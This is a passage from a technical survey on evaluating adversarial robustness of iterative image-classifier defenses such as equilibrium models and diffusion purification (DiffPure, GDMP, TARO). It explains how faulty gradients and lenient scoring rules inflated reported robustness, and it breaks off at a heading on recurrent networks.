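Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, repeated the test with direct backpropagation through the solver, using the standard version of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The classifier without SODEF had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. With SODEF, robust accuracy was 57.76% under adjoint gradients and 49.28% under direct backpropagation. SODEF therefore appeared to add four points when attacked with adjoint gradients, but with the better gradients it scored more than four points below the undefended classifier.

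AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack evidently did not make up for the poor adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim explain that the adjoint method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. SODEF's pull toward equilibrium points would magnify errors when the method reconstructs earlier states, although Lee and Kim did not measure this. They found a much larger gap between the two kinds of gradient for DiffPure, a diffusion-based defense.

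### Equilibrium models and the implicit gradient

A deep equilibrium model has a single layer $f$, which receives both the current state $z$ and the image $x$. The output is the equilibrium, the state $z^*$ that satisfies

$$z^* = f(z^*, x).$$

A solver looks for $z^*$ directly. To find the gradient, differentiate both sides with respect to $x$. Writing $J$ for the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to $z$ at the equilibrium gives

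$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = J\,\frac{dz^*}{dx} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

The input gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} (I - J^\top)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z^*).$$

This is called implicit differentiation. The program can avoid inverting the matrix by running a second solver to find the vector $u$ that satisfies $u = J^\top u + \nabla\ell(z^*)$, then multiplying $u$ by $(\partial f/\partial x)^\top$. The calculation uses none of the forward solver's intermediate states, so memory use stays constant.

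The formula assumes that the forward solver reached the equilibrium. If the solver stops early, the formula gives the derivative of neither the state the program returned nor the true equilibrium.

### Stopping the backward solution early

The backward solver can stop early too. If every eigenvalue of $J$ has magnitude below 1, the inverse is the sum of an infinite series:

$$(I - J^\top)^{-1} = I + J^\top + (J^\top)^2 + (J^\top)^3 + \dots$$

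Starting from $u = 0$, each application of $u \leftarrow J^\top u + \nabla\ell$ adds one term. Stopping after a few terms changes the gradient's direction as well as its size, because it leaves out more in some directions than in others.

Suppose the state has two coordinates, $J$ multiplies the first by 0.99 and the second by 0.1, and the output gradient is (1, 1). The exact inverse multiplies the first coordinate by $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ and the second by $1/(1-0.1) \approx 1.11$, giving (100, 1.11). The first five terms of the series give (4.90, 1.11). The second coordinate is nearly exact, but the first is about 20 times too small, and the vector's direction is off by about 12 degrees.

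This rotation can reverse the sign that PGD uses. If brightening a pixel raises the first coordinate of $f$ by 0.1 per unit and lowers the second by 1, the exact derivative of the loss for that pixel is $10 - 1.11 = 8.89$. With five terms it is $0.49 - 1.11 = -0.62$, so PGD darkens a pixel that it should brighten. The sign is correct with 12 terms, but the first coordinate takes 459 terms to come within 1% of its exact value.

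### When the forward solver does not converge

In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) trained equilibrium models on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples at a budget of 8/255. Their DEQ-Large has about 10 million parameters, about as many as ResNet-18. They trained some models with the implicit gradient and others with an unrolled gradient. The unrolled gradient starts from the solver's final state, applies five more iterations of $z \leftarrow 0.5z + 0.5f(z, x)$, and backpropagates through only those five.

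One DEQ-Large, trained with the implicit gradient, used only 8 forward and 7 backward solver iterations. It never came close to an equilibrium, since at every state $z$ it reached, the distance between $z$ and $f(z,x)$ was more than 75% of the length of $f(z,x)$. Ten steps of PGD with the implicit gradient raised its accuracy from 78.24% on clean inputs to 79.97%. PGD with the unrolled gradient reduced accuracy to 37.07%, and Square Attack reduced it to 5.95%.

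Yang and colleagues fixed this by training with 18 forward and 20 backward iterations. The solver then converged, and PGD with the implicit gradient reduced accuracy to 39.92%, compared with 47.20% under Square Attack. Keeping the small iteration counts and penalizing large Jacobians during training did not work. In the run with the strongest penalty, the largest eigenvalue of $J$ still grew well past 1, where the series above diverges, while accuracy under PGD stayed over 60%. Training may have encouraged the masking, since the model trained only on adversarial examples made with the same faulty gradient.

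### Why intermediate states looked more robust

Masking also occurred in models whose solver converged. The forward solver's intermediate states have the same shape as its final state, so the classification layer can make predictions from them too. For a DEQ-Large trained with the unrolled gradient, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 42.67% at the final state and 51.90% at the third. For another DEQ-Large, trained with the implicit gradient and 50 solver iterations in both the forward and backward passes, accuracy was 36.70% at the final state and 73.93% at the most robust earlier state.

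The difference arises because the attack's gradient, whether implicit or unrolled, starts from the final state and doesn't account for the path that led there. An image that fools the model at the final state may not fool it at an earlier one, so the scores for earlier states resemble those from a transfer attack. A defender could exploit this by stopping the solver early or averaging its states, and a standard attack would then overstate the model's robustness.

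Yang and colleagues developed two ways to estimate the gradient at an intermediate state $z_n$. One, the simultaneous adjoint, updates a backward vector $u_n$ alongside the forward solver:

$$v_n = J_n^\top u_n + \nabla\ell(z_n) - u_n, \qquad u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta B_n v_n.$$

Here $J_n$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $z_n$, $\beta$ is a step size, and $v_n$ measures how far $u_n$ is from solving the backward equation at $z_n$. The forward solver, Broyden's method, keeps a running estimate of the inverse of $J - I$. The update uses the transpose of that estimate as $B_n$, which keeps the backward calculation consistent with the forward one. The attack multiplies $u_n$ by $(\partial f/\partial x)^\top$ to obtain an input gradient.

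The attacker can instead unroll a few damped iterations from $z_n$ and backpropagate through them. Few iterations worked better than many. The strongest attack on the third state of the DEQ-Large with unrolled training came from a single iteration starting at the first state. The attacker can also average the gradients from all the states.

### Results of the stronger attacks

The table gives accuracy for the two versions of DEQ-Large under ten-step PGD. The standard attack uses the unrolled gradient at the final state, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy that Yang and colleagues found with any of their gradients.

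| Training | State used for the prediction | Clean | Standard PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled gradient | Final | 78.03% | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| Unrolled gradient | Early | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% |
| Unrolled gradient | Average of all | 79.67% | 49.02% | 47.12% |
| Implicit gradient, 50 iterations | Final | 73.51% | 36.70% | 36.70% |
| Implicit gradient, 50 iterations | Early | 86.98% | 73.93% | 12.44% |
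| Implicit gradient, 50 iterations | Average of all | 75.12% | 39.18% | 39.18% |

The early states were the weakest, although they had looked the most robust. Unrolling from an intermediate state gave the 29.38%, and the simultaneous adjoint gave the 12.44%. Averaging the states was more robust, probably because the attacker has to succeed against many states at once.

The unrolled gradient, computed with five damped iterations, gave PGD a better attack direction than solving the backward equation more precisely. On the DEQ-Large with unrolled training, raising the number of backward iterations from 7 to as many as 20 lowered accuracy under PGD by about one point, while switching from the implicit gradient to the unrolled one lowered it from 48.03% to 42.67%.

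Equilibrium models stayed competitive with ordinary networks after these attacks. The comparison below uses equilibrium models that have unrolled training and average their states, including the larger DEQ-XL. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network similar in size to DEQ-XL.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
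| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

AutoAttack is normally stronger than ten-step PGD, but it was weaker on both equilibrium models. Yang and colleagues suggest that it overfits to the gradient it uses, so its examples work less well when the prediction also depends on other states. Since every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the best available figure for DEQ-XL is the 51.70% from PGD. Although DEQ-XL seems more robust than WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack, this figure is half a point below WRN-34-10's lowest score. DEQ-Large's lowest score is 1.4 points below ResNet-18's.

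The gaps could be somewhat wider. Yang and colleagues took the figures for the ordinary networks from another paper. For the equilibrium models, they reported the lowest accuracy under any single attack instead of counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

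## Diffusion purification: gradients through a long denoising chain

Diffusion purification puts a long, randomized loop in front of an ordinary classifier. Like PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, it moves the input toward more typical images, but it uses a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise through many small denoising steps. The defense first adds noise to the input to drown out any adversarial perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. For one such defense, DiffPure, published estimates of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 range from 10% to 81%. Most of this spread comes from how the attackers computed their gradients and how they counted successes, and comparing results from the several groups that attacked DiffPure helps to separate the two.

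### Adding and removing noise

A diffusion model learns from images that grow noisier over a fixed number of steps, commonly 1,000. Step $t$ scales the image down slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise $z_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z_t.$$

The small constants $\beta_t$ set the amount of noise. A sum of Gaussian noise is again Gaussian, so a program can jump straight from the original image to step $t$:

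$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise up to step 100 on CIFAR-10. If $\beta_t$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over the 1,000 steps, a common choice, $\bar\alpha_{100}$ is about 0.90. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and each color value receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. On the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models usually use, a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the noise is about five times as large.

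To remove the noise, the defense works back from step 100 to step 0. At each step, a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image $\hat x_t$. The defense subtracts a small part of this estimate, rescales the result slightly and adds a little fresh noise:

$$\hat x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(\hat x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t.$$

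The denoising network has tens of layers and runs at every step, so *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) counts thousands of layers between the input and the classifier.

Two other defenses change this procedure. GDMP purifies a CIFAR-10 image four times, with 36 denoising steps each time. At every step, it also pulls the current image toward the input by subtracting a multiple of $\nabla_{\hat x_t} D(\hat x_t, x)$, where $D$ measures the distance between them. This pull, called guidance, helps preserve the image's content. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the input, so guidance is the only way the input affects the result.

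### Checkpointing

Ordinary backpropagation through a diffusion purifier stores the intermediate values from each run of the denoising network, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Kang and colleagues tested an earlier attack that stored the whole computation graph, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics card, and found that it could not run with 30 steps.

Checkpointing avoids this by storing only the image at the end of each step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 100 of them take up about 1.2 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. The backward pass then rebuilds the graph one step at a time, beginning with the last. Write step $k$ as $h_k = f_k(h_{k-1})$, and let $v_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_k$. The program

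1. loads the stored state $h_{k-1}$ and runs step $k$ again, this time recording every operation;
2. multiplies the output by $v_k$, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a single number, treating $v_k$ as a constant;
3. differentiates this number with respect to $h_{k-1}$, which gives $J_k^\top v_k = v_{k-1}$;
4. deletes the graph for step $k$ and moves on to step $k-1$.

When the backward pass reaches the first noisy image, the program multiplies the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{100}}$ to obtain the gradient at the input. The procedure requires one extra forward pass. Kang and colleagues could use it to differentiate through 1,000 steps with nearly constant memory.

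The gradient is exact only if each recomputed step matches the original. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, verify this in their implementation, DiffGrad, by comparing every recomputed state with the stored one. The requirement is less strict for the noise $z_t$ in DiffPure, because each step adds the noise, so it drops out of the derivative and the Jacobian depends only on the stored state.

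### Estimates from a single purification

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, using gradients from the adjoint method, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy. They scored each adversarial image by purifying it once and checking the label, which was the usual practice at the time.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, a shorter chain that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps (for example, 10 instead of 100). The chain is short enough for the program to store its whole graph. The attack uses the surrogate in both the forward and backward passes, so the gradient is exact for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the real defense. The finished adversarial image then goes through the real defense.

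Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the surrogate. Under BPDA, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45%. GDMP's accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% when the attack used the surrogate.

BPDA with the identity in the backward pass reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, but it is weak against diffusion purification. The identity assumes that any small change to the input reaches the classifier unaltered. A denoiser that has to remove noise five times as large as the perturbation can only preserve changes that resemble parts of a real image, so it probably removes much of a perturbation computed from the classifier's gradient.

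Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD on DiffPure, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60% with the same surrogate. They recommend PGD with EOT for these defenses, using full gradients when memory allows and the surrogate otherwise. Their PGD ran for 200 iterations and averaged gradients over 20 random draws per iteration.

The DiffPure estimates in the table come from purifying the finished adversarial image only once. Kassis and colleagues measured the 48.05% with corrected checkpointing and quote the 62.11% from Liu and colleagues, who used an earlier implementation.

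| Source | Gradient and attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Identity in the backward pass (BPDA) | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint, PGD | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint, AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate, AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Liu and colleagues | Checkpointing, AutoAttack | 62.11% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing, AutoAttack | 48.05% |
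| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate, PGD | 46.84% |

*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with checkpointed gradients, PGD and many EOT draws, and reports a similar 45.83% with 100 denoising steps. Estimates from four groups are thus within about two points of one another, although their attacks differ. The first three rows overstate DiffPure's robustness by more than 20 points.

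The 14-point fall from 62.11% to 48.05% reflects both the corrected gradients and less noisy averages. Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack iterations but averaged 128 random draws at each one. Scoring did not cause the fall, since both evaluations purified the final image once.

### What DiffAttack and DiffHammer added

Kang and colleagues believed that gradients vanish or explode on their way through the denoising chain. They therefore added a loss that acts along the way. If $x_t$ is the noisy image on the way up and $\hat x_t$ is the image at the same noise level on the way down, DiffAttack maximizes

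$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[a(t)\,d(x_t, \hat x_t)\bigr],$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ and $a(t)$ are weights. The second term pushes the denoised images away from the noisy ones they should match. At a step early in the denoising, this term has only a short path back to the input. The attack worked best when Kang and colleagues applied the extra loss at steps spread evenly over the chain.

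DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%, from the 70.64% Nie and colleagues had measured. It's unclear how much DiffAttack's extra loss term contributed, because accounts differ on how the attack computed gradients. Kang and colleagues describe checkpointing as part of the attack on all diffusion purifiers, while Kassis and colleagues say DiffAttack still used the adjoint method for DiffPure. But the 48.05% in the table came from a standard attack without the extra term, so better gradients alone can account for nearly all of the 24-point fall.

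Kang and colleagues also tried gradient-free attacks. Accuracy was 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square Attack, compared with 89.02% on unaltered images. Both figures are above the adjoint result of 70.64%, so a tester using only these attacks as a check would not have learned that 70.64% was far too high.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random draws can mislead the attack, because draws on which the image is hard to break may pull the average in an unhelpful direction. DiffHammer concentrates on the vulnerable draws instead. They also point out that scoring a single purification ignores an attacker who resubmits the same image until the defense fails, so they purify each image several times during the attack and count the attack as successful if even one purification leads to an error.

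### Errors in the backward pass

Kassis and colleagues examined how earlier attacks computed their gradients and identified five sources of error. They measured the error from each source on a single CIFAR-10 image, so the results show how large these errors can be but not their typical size.

Earlier attacks typically averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 random samples. Kassis and colleagues computed this average 20 times for each number of samples and measured how much the results differed. The differences shrank quickly as the number of samples grew and leveled off at around 64. Ten samples still gave a usable gradient, and they used ten in many of their own attacks to save time.

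**Mismatched time steps.** Many programs solve the denoising equation with the torchsde library, which converts the starting time to its own number format. If the checkpointing code keeps the time in another format, rounding makes the two sets of time steps diverge, and the backward pass differentiates steps that the forward pass never took. The relative error is the length of the difference between the wrong and correct gradients, divided by the length of the correct one. It had passed 90% by 30 steps and reached 100% at DiffPure's 100 steps.

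A relative error of 100% does not establish Kassis and colleagues' conclusion that the wrong gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one. A wrong gradient of almost zero length would give the same error, as would one of the correct length at an angle of 60 degrees to the correct gradient. In the 60-degree case, PGD could still make some progress because many of the gradient's signs would be right.

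Failing to reproduce the forward pass's random noise in the backward pass does no harm in DiffPure, because the noise drops out of the derivative. It does matter for guided defenses whose guidance uses random numbers, so DiffGrad replays the same draws. The graphics library may also use a different convolution method when it repeats a step, but the resulting relative error in the gradient was only about 0.00007.

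In GDMP, the input affects every denoising step through the guidance. Plain checkpointing tracks gradients only through the sequence of images, so it misses these connections. The guidance is also a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software discards unless the programmer requests them. The gradient's relative error rose with the length of the chain and exceeded $10^4$ at GDMP's usual setting.

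An error of that size means that the incomplete gradient was far longer than the complete one. A one-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose each step is

$$h_k = 1.1\,h_{k-1} - 0.3\,(h_{k-1} - x),$$

where the second term is the guidance and $h_0 = x$. The correct derivative of $h_k$ with respect to $x$ follows $d_k = 0.8\,d_{k-1} + 0.3$ and settles at 1.5. If the program treats the guidance as a constant, the derivative becomes $1.1^k$, which is about 31 after 36 steps and keeps growing. The guidance stabilizes the chain, and a backward pass that ignores it sees an unstable one.

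Lee and Kim's surrogate uses large steps in both the forward and backward passes. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer's code misapplied it by running the forward pass in steps of 0.01, storing the images, and then differentiating steps of 0.02 at those stored images. The resulting gradients had a relative error of about 100%. The surrogate works much better when applied correctly, though still slightly worse than exact gradients. When Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with a majority vote over ten purifications, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.75% with the surrogate and 39.45% with exact gradients, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

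The clearest evidence that such errors matter comes from a test that Kassis and colleagues ran under Liu and colleagues' scoring rule, which purifies the finished adversarial image 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any of the 20 labels is wrong. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%, and GDMP's from 40.97% to 10.55%. A larger search is unlikely to explain these drops, because the scoring was the same and the new attack ran for just 20 iterations with ten draws each.

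### One sample, worst case or majority vote

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one purification of adversarial image $i$ leads to the correct label. Over $S$ images, the expected score from a single purification is the average of $p_i$. If the attacker gets $N$ attempts and needs only one error, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\,N}.$$

A majority vote over many purifications counts almost every image with $p_i$ above one half as correct. If every image had $p_i = 0.9$, the same defense and adversarial images would score 90% with a single purification, 35% with worst-of-ten scoring, and nearly 100% with a majority vote.

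The right rule depends on how people use the system. A spammer can resubmit a message as often as needed, so the worst case is realistic for spam filtering. The majority vote measures a different defense, which purifies each input several times before deciding.

Under worst-of-ten scoring, Wang and colleagues' implementation of PGD with full gradients left DiffPure with 36.91% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% under the same scoring rule, but they switched from PGD to AutoAttack as well as correcting the gradients, so the corrections may not explain the whole drop. Their BPDA result still suggests that the older gradients were poor. BPDA with the identity substitute had been very weak under Lee and Kim's scoring, yet here it left 32.81%, lower than the 36.91% from supposedly full gradients.

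The next table gives Kassis and colleagues' results with 256 test images, ten purifications and up to 100 attack iterations. Every attack except BPDA uses DiffGrad.

| Defense | Attack | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
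| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | AutoAttack | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Worst-case scoring is harsher here than the name "worst of ten" suggests. The program purifies the image ten times at every attack iteration and stops at the first error, so an image may have to be classified correctly 1,000 times in a row. An image with a 99.9% chance of being classified correctly each time would pass all 1,000 only 37% of the time. Kassis and colleagues purified each unaltered image only once when they measured accuracy, so their figure doesn't show how many unaltered images would pass the same repeated test.

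The scoring rule accounted for 18 points of the effect. With AutoAttack on the same classifier, DiffPure's accuracy was 35.16% with one purification per iteration and 17.19% with ten. Using 128 purifications, and also averaging the gradient over 128 draws, left accuracy at 17.58%. If chance errors were still breaking many of the surviving images, accuracy should have kept falling, so about a sixth of the images seem to resist this attack under almost any draw.

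The table also helps assess the two specialized attacks, DiffHammer and DiffAttack. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in the worst-of-ten column to random variation. On DiffPure, however, 26 of the 256 images were still classified correctly after DiffHammer and 44 after plain AutoAttack, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. DiffHammer concentrates on vulnerable draws, which makes sense when a single error is enough. This helps less when the attacker must cause errors in a majority of draws, and on GDMP it made the attack considerably weaker. DiffAttack's extra loss gave no clear benefit with correct gradients. On ImageNet, a data set of larger photographs, DiffAttack left one classifier with a majority-vote accuracy of 42.21% at a budget of 4/255, while the standard attack left it with 32.81%.

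MimicDiffusion shows the largest fall in robust accuracy, from an originally reported 92.67%. The input affects purification only through the guidance, so an implementation that drops the guidance gradients has no useful gradient. Kassis and colleagues restored these gradients and measured 2.73%, but they counted the worst result over 128 purifications, which the original evaluation did not. Under a majority vote over 128 purifications, the accuracy was 25.78%.

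The majority-vote result limits how much the scoring can explain. A vote goes wrong only if at most half of the purifications give the correct label. Single purifications could therefore average at most 63% accuracy, even if they were always right on the 25.78% that the vote got right and right half the time on the rest. At least 30 of the 90 points therefore came from the stronger attack.

These evaluations use so few images because the attacks are slow. One gradient averaged over 128 draws takes about 53 seconds on a high-end graphics card, so 100 iterations take roughly an hour and a half per image unless the attack succeeds early. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set could take up to 20 months on one card. With 256 images, a score near 40% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

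### Vanishing gradients, faulty gradients or real protection

Kang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of attacking diffusion purification mainly to vanishing and exploding gradients. They infer this from the depth of the computation graph and report no gradient norms in their main text. A norm can be estimated from measurements by Kassis and colleagues. When the graphics library changed its convolution method, the gradient through DiffPure's 100 steps changed by about 0.0001 in absolute terms and 0.0000728 in relative terms. Dividing the absolute change by the relative change gives a gradient norm of about 1.4. For comparison, shrinking a gradient by 10% at each of 100 steps would reduce it to a few hundred-thousandths of its starting size.

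That is one image, and a gradient of normal length can still point in a poor direction. But the success of standard attacks after 10 or 20 iterations suggests that DiffPure's exact gradients are informative. Each denoising step changes the image only a little, much like a block in a residual network. *ADBM* offers indirect support, reporting that fewer denoising steps did not significantly change DiffPure's robustness with DDIM, a sampler that can skip steps. If the length of the chain were preventing a full-gradient attack from finding adversarial examples, shortening it should have lowered the measured robustness. With the ordinary sampler, robustness did fall, but so did accuracy on unaltered images, so that result is hard to interpret.

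Kassis and colleagues present a theorem to explain why exact gradients work. They treat each denoising step as having parameters that depend on the input, and argue that the attack reshapes the purification process so that it generates adversarial images, even though the denoising network's weights never change. They prove that the averaged gradient through the whole defense points toward a higher expected probability of misclassification, with an error that shrinks as the number of draws grows. This justifies attacking the defense end to end, but it doesn't predict how often the attack will succeed within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

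A third view is that randomness provides real protection. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the randomness of these defenses has raised concerns about gradient masking. But Liu and colleagues, who study diffusion purification from what they call a stochastic perspective, see that randomness as the source of the robustness. According to Kassis and colleagues, Liu's group holds that the attack fails because random noise hides the classifier's weak points.

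The majority-vote results give this view some support. DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy with ten votes and 47.72% with 128, although the attack on the 128-vote version also averaged 128 draws and so had better gradients. GDMP rose from 16.80% to 32.81%. With so many votes, the final label hardly depends on chance, so an unexpected draw no longer makes the attack fail. The attacker needs a perturbation that works on most draws at once, and these appear to be harder to find within 8/255. An undefended classifier of the same kind has 0% accuracy under PGD. The figures for DiffPure and GDMP are still only upper bounds, and nobody has shown that a longer or better search would not lower them.

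All three explanations contribute, but not equally. Incorrect or approximate gradients account for more than 20 points of DiffPure's single-purification scores. A lenient scoring rule hid a further weakness against repeated attempts. Randomness seems to provide some protection, particularly with voting. The evidence for vanishing gradients in this defense is weak.

Kassis and colleagues also broke the voting version with a low-frequency attack, which changes neighboring pixels together so that the added noise is less likely to mask the change. It reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with 128 votes to about 3%. The attack limits a measure of how different two images look to a person, rather than limiting the change in each color value to 8/255. The result therefore shows that the defense fails under a different threat model, but it doesn't change the 8/255 figures.

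### TARO and other defenses that optimize at test time

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, respond to these findings with a purifier that runs an optimization loop instead of the usual denoising chain. At each update, it adds noise to the current image at two or more levels and denoises each copy. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse image $u_c$ that should contain little of the attack, and the lightly noised one gives a fine image $u_f$ with more detail. TARO combines them into a target,

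$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c),$$

and moves the current image toward it. With $\gamma = 1.4$, the setting for CIFAR-10, the target lies beyond the fine image. The loop runs for 20 updates.

The main results are 93.41% accuracy on unaltered images and 88.27% under PGD with EOT, far above any figure for DiffPure. However, the attack used what Wesego and Rooshenas call a one-step gradient approximation instead of differentiating through all 20 updates. Incomplete gradients of this kind made earlier purifiers look strong.

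They also ran AutoAttack with EOT through the complete loop, on 128 images. The same version of TARO kept 71.09%, or 17 points less. A second version, which adds a model of adversarial perturbations trained on generated attacks, kept 87.50%, about the same as its 86.91% under the approximate gradient. AAOpt, an earlier defense by Wesego and Rooshenas that uses the same kind of model, kept 85.54%. The difference between these two defenses is only two or three images, so most of the robustness in this test may come from the perturbation model and not from TARO's combination of noise levels.

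The full-gradient figures may be too high as well. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack nearly 17 points weaker than PGD on DiffPure with the same gradients. TARO's PGD test used approximate gradients and its full-gradient test used AutoAttack, so neither test combined PGD with full gradients, as Lee and Kim recommend.

Another question is how the attack treats the target $u$. If the loop takes plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ on the squared distance to the target, each update is

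$$h_{k+1} = h_k - 2\eta\,\bigl(h_k - u(h_k)\bigr), \qquad J = (1-2\eta)\,I + 2\eta\,J_u,$$

where $J_u$ is the Jacobian of the target. TARO holds $u$ constant when it computes its own update, which saves time. If the attack's backward pass also treats $u$ as constant, the second term of $J$ disappears and only a multiple of the identity remains. The attack then amounts to BPDA with the identity, which is weak against diffusion purifiers.

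Wesego and Rooshenas state that they hold the target constant only for the purifier's update. When they removed this shortcut as a check, accuracy under PGD fell from 88.27% to 86.51%. But removing it changes the defense as well as the gradient the attack uses, so the 71.09% from the complete loop is better evidence.

Wesego and Rooshenas found this kind of error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier from another group that optimizes an image's representation in CLIP, a model that relates images to text. CLIPure's two versions were reported to have robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% under AutoAttack. The inner loop computes a gradient at every update, but PyTorch by default does not keep the information needed to differentiate that gradient again. When Wesego and Rooshenas changed one option to keep it, both accuracies fell to 0%. More EOT draws would not have helped, because the same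 term would have been missing from every draw.

Wesego and Rooshenas also ran the low-frequency attack on 64 images with 20 random draws. It reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0%, so its perturbations were strong enough to fool a purified classifier. Under direct attack, TARO with the perturbation model kept 90.10% accuracy, close to its accuracy on unaltered images. On the examples made for DiffPure, TARO's accuracy was 94.7%, less than five points higher than under direct attack. With so few images, that difference is little evidence that the direct attack was optimizing effectively through TARO's loop.

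## Recurrent, spiking and looped networks

Recurrent networks, spiking networks and looped language models apply the same weights many times to an evolving state. Because this repetition is part of the model rather than an added defense, the training code usually contains a backward pass that an attacker can reuse. But that backward pass may omit parts of the derivative that an attack needs, even if training works without them.

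### Backpropagation through time

Suppose a network updates its state by $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x_k)$ and makes its prediction from the last state, $h_n$. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian of step $k$ with respect to the previous state, and $B_i$ the Jacobian of step $i$ with respect to the input $x_i$. The gradient for that input is

$$\nabla_{x_i} L = B_i^\top J_{i+1}^\top \cdots J_n^\top\, \nabla\ell(h_n).$$

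Backpropagation through time unrolls the network and computes all these gradients in one backward pass from step $n$ to step 1. The gradient for the first input passes through $n-1$ state Jacobians, while the gradient for the last passes through none. If each Jacobian shrinks the gradient by a factor of 0.9, the gradient for the first of 1,000 inputs rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget still moves most of the inputs by a full step. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, it moves each input in proportion to its gradient, so the last 22 inputs receive 99% of the squared length of the first update. This allocation is optimal for a very small budget, but a larger change to an early input may do more damage if it pushes the state toward a different attractor.

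Gates change how quickly the gradient fades. An LSTM stores information in a memory cell $c_k$, which it updates by

$$c_k = f_k \odot c_{k-1} + i_k \odot g_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the forget gate $f_k$ and input gate $i_k$ are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. Along the direct path through the cell, the gradient is multiplied by every forget gate it passes. Over 100 steps, gates of 0.99 leave 37% of it, and gates of 0.5 leave about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. A gate near zero erases what came before, so a vanishing gradient correctly reflects that earlier content has almost no effect. An attacker might still be able to reopen the gate, but the gradient for doing so is small too, because the gate is a sigmoid with slope $f(1-f)$, which is about 0.001 at $f = 0.001$.

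To save memory, training programs often use truncated backpropagation, which stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps and treats the state at that point as a constant. If an attack targets a prediction at the end of the sequence, every input before the cutoff has a gradient of exactly zero. With 1,000 inputs and a window of 100, PGD never changes the first 900. Scaling up the loss doesn't help, because these gradients stay zero. When the model produces an output at every step, programs may cut the sequence into separate windows, and the attack ignores any effect of an input on outputs in later windows. Checkpointing also saves memory, but it keeps the full gradient.

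### The first attacks on recurrent networks

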